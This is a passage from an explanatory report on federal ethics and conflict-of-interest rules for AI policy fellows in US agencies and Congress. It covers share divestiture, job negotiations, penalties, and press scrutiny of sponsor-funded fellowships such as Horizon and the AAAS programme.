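Selling the asset removes the conflict and lets the fellow do the whole job. Listed shares take minutes to sell, unless a lock-up after a recent listing prevents it. Private shares are much harder to sell because the company usually has to consent or has the right to buy them first. The practical opportunity may be a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. The fellow doesn't control when that happens, and she has to recuse herself until a sale closes.

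She could ask the company to buy the shares back. But if the company pays above their value because she is joining the government, the payment raises the same problems under section 209 and the two-year recusal rule as accelerated vesting. She could also give the shares to a charity or an adult relative, as long as she keeps no interest in them, but giving them to her spouse or minor child would not help.

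Under section 1043 of the tax code, the president or the director of OGE may issue a certificate of divestiture, which defers the tax on the gain from a forced sale. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Divestiture of Stock and Purchase of Bonds by Incoming Secretary* explains that Congress created the certificate because officials who had to sell property could face extraordinary tax liabilities. The employee must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into US government securities or a diversified fund within 60 days of the sale.

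Suppose the engineer sells 600 shares in a listed developer for $57,000 and her tax basis in them was $7,000. Her gain is $50,000. At the 15% federal rate on long-term gains, she would owe $7,500, plus any state tax. With a certificate, she could put the full $57,000 into a diversified fund and owe no federal tax on the gain until she sold the fund. If she reinvested only $47,000, she would owe tax on $10,000 of the gain now, or $1,500. For an early employee with a $2 million gain, the tax could be as much as $476,000 at the top combined federal rate of 23.8%.

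OGE said in a 2006 memo that IPA appointees are eligible for a certificate of divestiture and IPA detailees are not. Section 1043 covers officers and employees of the executive branch. An appointee is an employee, but a detailee counts as one only for the laws listed in section 3374. That list still omits section 1043, so the memo's conclusion appears to hold. Section 1043 also expressly excludes special government employees. A prospective fellow with a large gain should therefore ask for an IPA appointment, or an ordinary term appointment of more than 130 days, before signing a detail agreement. She should also wait to sell until she has started work and received the certificate, and stay recused in the meantime.

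A request for a Certificate of Divestiture goes first to the agency's chief ethics official and then to OGE. In *Procedures for requesting a Certificate of Divestiture*, Cusick (2006) warned agencies that many requests were incomplete and that the resulting delays could prolong employees' recusals. A two-month delay would take up a sixth of a one-year fellowship.

### The Collin Burns case

A person with ties to an AI company may be unable to take up a post even after resolving a financial conflict. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. The department then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

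Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, cited a Washington Post account that Burns was asked to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company over limits on military use of its models. Fall resigned in July, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

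Neither account attributes Burns's removal to section 208. The statute's list does not include former employers, so his past work at Anthropic did not disqualify him under it. But because Anthropic was still private in April, keeping even one share would have required him to stay out of its testing agreements and probably any standard written for frontier developers. Those matters would have made up so much of the director's job that his only realistic choices would have been to sell or get a waiver.

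### Job talks and other changes during a placement

A fellow can begin with no conflicts and acquire one later. Her husband may change jobs, a rise in the share price may take her holding over a limit, or one company may buy a stake in another. In June 2025, Axios reported that Meta had agreed to pay about $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. A fellow who owned Meta shares and was working on a Scale AI contract would have needed to speak to her ethics official that day.

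The most common risk for AI fellows is probably the search for their next job. Section 208 applies to a prospective employer's interests once negotiations begin. OGE's non-criminal rules take effect earlier, when a fellow is "seeking employment". Sending a company an unsolicited CV is enough, as is giving a recruiter any answer other than a refusal.

Suppose an OpenAI recruiter writes to a fellow who is helping to negotiate a testing agreement with the company. If she replies that she isn't interested, she can keep working on the agreement. If she replies that she would like to talk when her fellowship ends in June, she has only postponed the discussion and must stop work on the agreement. She must also not work on any rule for frontier developers that would directly and predictably affect OpenAI. If she had instead sent the company a CV and heard nothing, the restriction would end after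 two months.

Employees who file the public disclosure report must notify their ethics official in writing within three business days of starting negotiations for a future job. For other fellows, it is safest to recuse themselves from matters affecting a prospective employer before replying to it. A fellow who applies to several frontier developers at once may have to recuse herself from so much that she can no longer do her job, so it makes sense to wait until her main work is finished before applying.

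Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, discussed a job with Boeing while negotiating with the company over a multibillion-dollar lease of tanker aircraft. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate section 208 and received nine months in prison. Boeing's chief financial officer, who had discussed the job with her, also went to prison.

### Penalties and enforcement

Under 18 U.S.C. 216, a violation of section 208 carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful. Fines for an individual can generally reach $100,000, or $250,000 if the violation is wilful. The Justice Department can instead sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation or the amount the person received for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the government may also cancel a contract that the violation affected.

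Prosecutions are rare. The section 208 cases in OGE's annual survey of federal prosecutors typically involve officials who steered contracts or other government business to a company in which they or a relative had an interest. A policy adviser with a modest shareholding is a less likely target, but the case of Lester Crawford, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, is a precedent. He pleaded guilty in 2006 to charges that included a conflict of interest, having led the agency's working group on obesity while he and his wife owned shares in food and drink companies such as PepsiCo. He received probation and a fine of about $90,000.

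Violations may be common even though prosecutions are few, because an agency may not keep the records that would reveal them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office audited the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security, which had brought in staff from national laboratories under the IPA to manage research programmes. Some of the programmes' money went to the same laboratories. The audit found that the department lacked adequate controls to prevent conflicts and had not properly documented these managers' role in funding decisions. An AI office that borrows experts from universities and also funds university research could easily make the same mistake.

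The most recent dispute involves Kupor, the director of OPM, which oversees IPA assignments. In August 2026, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked the agency's inspector general to investigate him. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) alleges that he promoted Tech Force while owning stock in one of its partner companies, the share-trading platform Robinhood. He reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of the stock in June 2026. An OPM spokesperson replied that the ethics review at his confirmation had not required him to sell, because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

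That reply does not settle the question, because section 208 does not require a financial relationship between the agency and the company. The test is whether Kupor took a substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect Robinhood's finances. Choosing Robinhood as a partner could well be a particular matter. It is harder to show that a recruitment partnership would predictably change the finances of a large listed company. CREW asks the inspector general to establish what role Kupor had in the choice.

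## Sponsors, donors and the press scrutiny of 2023

Press criticism of AI fellows has focused on who pays them, while the rules on shares, waivers and selling mostly concern what a fellow or her family owns. In 2022 and 2023, reporters traced some fellows' salaries to technology billionaires and AI companies, and critics called this a conflict of interest. Section 208 applies to little of what they described. Many of the fellows worked in Congress, which the statute does not cover. For fellows in agencies, the statute does not treat a donor's financial interests as the fellow's own.

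### What the press reported

The first reports were about the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who has invested in several AI companies. In March 2022, Politico reported that more than a dozen of the office's staff had been associates of Schmidt and that his charitable arm had indirectly paid two salaries there, according to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* (Becker's Hospital Review). Winters (2022) also notes in *Playing Both Sides* that the office's lawyers had urged another staff member to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship, and that two officials had kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a research centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

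Schmidt gave the salary money through Schmidt Futures, and it passed through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit. Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company, so it could not itself send people to agencies under the IPA. *Working the Refs*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 24 FAS fellows in government, including at the Energy and Education departments. Senator Charles Grassley (2023) then asked the science office to list every IPA assignee whose salary FAS paid and to explain how the office checked for conflicts.

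Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors to the FAS fund and had no control over appointments. That is hard to reconcile with an email that Grassley quoted from Politico's reporting, in which a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a particular fellow. The email does not show that Schmidt Futures chose him, but it suggests that officials saw the donor, not FAS, as paying him.

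In October 2023, Politico covered Horizon in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first cohort in 2022 and was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

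Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies be required to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks such as RAND.

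Open Philanthropy had several ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work.

In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme with a more direct link to industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit that has placed scientists in government for 50 years, had sent six "rapid response" AI fellows to the Senate that October. They worked for the Banking Committee and for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Foundations, other nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000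 from Horizon.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies for money. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked.

Coverage continued after 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It pointed to a fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give US customers priority for advanced chips over foreign buyers. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. By 2026, critics were raising similar concerns about US Tech Force, whose recruits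 can keep unvested stock in their companies.

### The dispute over influence

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests, or draft legislation or brief lawmakers on subjects where those funders could gain. He made the same argument about the AAAS fellows, comparing them to Banking Committee staff on a bank's payroll. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who backs each fellow.

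Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said that fellows disagree about those risks. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

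The evidence on selection is mixed. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 inviting candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The fellowship did at first seek people who shared its funder's concerns, but this does not show that it rejected others. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have since published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

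Critics also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about who would gain from the policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller competitors. This disagreement would not matter under section 208, because a predictable loss is as disqualifying as a gain.

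Supporters of fellowships argue that government has too few technical staff of its own. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, says less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working on a cybersecurity bill as a House aide. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, and he was deeply uncomfortable having to take them to a large technology company. An office without its own expert may depend on industry more than one with a sponsored fellow.

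Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that most fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds lasting expertise. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to have fellows, but a weaker reason to assign one to a bill that her funder cares about, at least where the office could give her other technical work.

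### Donors and section 208

Suppose a Horizon fellow on an IPA detail at the Department of Commerce is helping to draft the rule for frontier developers. Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic and finances Open Philanthropy, which funds Horizon, which pays the fellow. Section 208 treats Horizon's financial interests as hers because she is its employee, but not those of Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, because she works for neither.

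The rule may change the value of Moskovitz's stake, but it does not change what Horizon owns or owes. The possibility that a richer Moskovitz would give Horizon more is too speculative to count, even though he has promised his Anthropic returns to philanthropy, because it depends on how he later chooses to spend the money. The fellow may therefore work on the rule if she has no other conflict.

If FAS employed the fellow and itself applied to her department for a grant, she would have to stay out of the review, however small the grant. Horizon reports taking no government money, so this conflict is more likely to arise for detailees from universities and research groups. The part-time jobs at the Broad Institute were also closer to what section 208 covers than the Schmidt-funded salaries were, because the two officials still worked for the institute.

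A donor can also create a conflict by giving shares instead of cash. If Horizon received OpenAI shares and kept them, it would have a financial interest in OpenAI, and so would any fellow it employed who knew about the gift. OGE exempts listed securities of any value that a charity holds as an investment. The exemption normally covers the charity's employees if they play no part in its investment decisions and the charity's only relationship with the company is as an investor. Donated Anthropic shares could qualify, because the company has traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, but OpenAI shares could not, because that company is still private.

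Fellows may not know who the original donors are. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists 2024 grants of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people recommend grants without being named as the donor in such filings. This anonymity matters little under section 208, which does not count donors' interests, but it makes Stretton's standard hard to apply.

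### Why a sponsor may pay an IPA detailee

Section 3374 applies section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, to IPA detailees. This seems at first to make every sponsor-paid detail illegal.

But Congress also assumed in section 3374 that the home organisation would go on paying the detailee. She is entitled to agency pay only if her home salary is below the rate for the job, according to GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The agency may reimburse the home organisation for all, some or none of her salary. Section 3372 applies these provisions to people from universities and eligible nonprofits, as OpenJurist's *Assignments to and from States* shows. Congress can hardly have authorised unreimbursed details and criminalised the detailee's salary in the same section.

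If a sponsor pays a detailee $110,000 and the agency job would warrant $130,000, the agency can make up the $20,000 difference. The sponsor should not offer her a $15,000 bonus for taking the government job, because the bonus would be extra pay for federal work rather than part of her ordinary salary. A sponsor also may not top up the pay of an IPA appointee, who draws a federal salary. Section 209 does not apply to people who serve without government pay, but an agency needs legal authority to accept unpaid work.

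The IPA's pay provisions fit a professor on her usual salary better than a fellow whose sponsor hires her only to place her in government. The Office of Personnel Management helps distinguish these cases by requiring that the person has already spent 90 days in a career position with the organization sending her. Horizon starts paying its fellows a salary when their placements begin. A fellow paid this way should ask the agency to confirm in writing which legal route it is using and why section 209 permits the salary.

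### The impartiality rule

The impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers some relationships that section 208 leaves out. It applies mainly to matters in which one of the parties, or a party's representative, has a "covered relationship" with the employee. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises her to take part.

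Covered relationships include:

- anyone with whom the employee has or seeks a business, contractual or other financial relationship, apart from routine consumer purchases
- relatives with whom she is close, and members of her household
- her spouse's employer
- any organisation she has worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor
- an organisation, other than a political party, in which she is an active participant.

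The past-employer provision matters most for people from AI companies. Suppose the engineer at the Department of Commerce left her company on June 1, 2026 and sold all her shares. Section 208 would no longer disqualify her, but until June 1, 2027 she would normally need authorisation to negotiate the agreement to test the company's next model. She could immediately help draft the rule for frontier developers, because the past-employer provision applies only when the company is a party to the matter.

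A fellow has a covered relationship with a sponsor that pays her, even if it is not formally her employer. She usually has none with a donor to the sponsor, because she has no dealings with the donor. This is less clear for Horizon's earliest fellows. Levine said that Horizon's founders started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly. If Open Philanthropy itself paid any of the fellows, they would have had a covered relationship with it.

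Under the rule, employees should also use the same process when another circumstance would raise a question about their impartiality, which can include work on an industry-wide rule. A fellow whose salary came almost entirely from one person with a large stake in Anthropic could reasonably raise that funding with her ethics official before working on the frontier-developer rule. This provision is the closest executive branch ethics rules come to Stretton's standard, but it depends largely on the fellow recognising the problem.

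To authorise an employee's participation, the agency must decide that the government's interest in her taking part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of its work. It considers the relationship, the effect on the other party's finances, her role, the sensitivity of the matter, and whether it could reassign the work or adjust her duties. An agency might let a former Anthropic engineer explain how a test works but keep her out of negotiations over the test's terms. It cannot use this process to excuse a conflict under section 208, which needs an exemption or a waiver.

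### Fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* stated that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the claim in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, as did the Washington Examiner. The IPA does not support the claim, because its definition of a federal agency, in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, does not list members' offices or committees. House and Senate rules govern outside-paid fellows in those offices.

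Under Senate Rule 41, a person on an outside salary may work full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year only if she agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code treats her as a Senate employee earning whatever her sponsor pays. If she works there for more than four weeks, her supervisor must also report the source and amount of her pay to the Ethics Committee. This report provides part of the disclosure Skaggs wanted. But for a rapid response fellow, the supervisor would most naturally name AAAS as the source, and so need not mention Microsoft or OpenAI.

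Senate Rule 37 is stricter than section 208 in one respect. Committee staff who earn more than $25,000 a year and work for more than 90 days must sell any substantial holding that the committee's actions may directly affect. They can keep the holding if the Ethics Committee gives written permission, or if the Ethics Committee and their supervisor accept another arrangement that keeps them out of the conflict. A Commerce Committee fellow with a large holding of OpenAI shares would have to sell it or qualify for one of these exceptions before working on AI bills.

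The requirement to sell does not apply in a senator's personal office. Staff there may not use their positions to advance legislation whose principal purpose is to benefit only themselves, their families or a limited class to which they belong. A bill to license AI developers for safety reasons would rarely fit that description, even if it helped a company whose shares a fellow owned.

The House Ethics Manual tells offices not to give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. This is close to Stretton's principle, but it refers only to the sponsor, not to its donors. A Horizon fellow in a House office could not work on a proposal to fund Horizon, but could probably work on one that affected Anthropic.

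The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's fellowships are a harder case, because a company that puts its name on a fellowship looks much more like a sponsor than one that gives to a pooled fund. In 2023 the foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy nonprofit, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

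### The programmes' own rules

TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says that fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest that would prevent them from taking part. The statement covers past, present and future activities, board memberships, consultancies and sources of financial support, as well as the interests of a partner or dependents. An unmarried partner's shares would therefore count, although they do not under section 208. Fellows must also follow the conduct rules for House and Senate employees, including limits on gifts and on payment for speeches and articles, and may have to file a financial disclosure statement.

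TechCongress also refuses corporate money and caps each funder's share of its budget, which makes a conflict of interest involving a donor less likely. It is wary of applicants who want to work on only one technology, and Moore told Bordelon that wanting to work only on AI was "a red flag." Horizon, by contrast, recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, so its fellows are more likely to work on the subjects its donors care about.

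Horizon relies more on keeping donors away from fellows' work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's fundraising policy requires independence from donors, and that Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. The host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work. These rules limit what a donor can ask for, but they do not stop a fellow from working on a policy in which a donor has a financial interest, so the host organisation has to decide whether to assign her that work.
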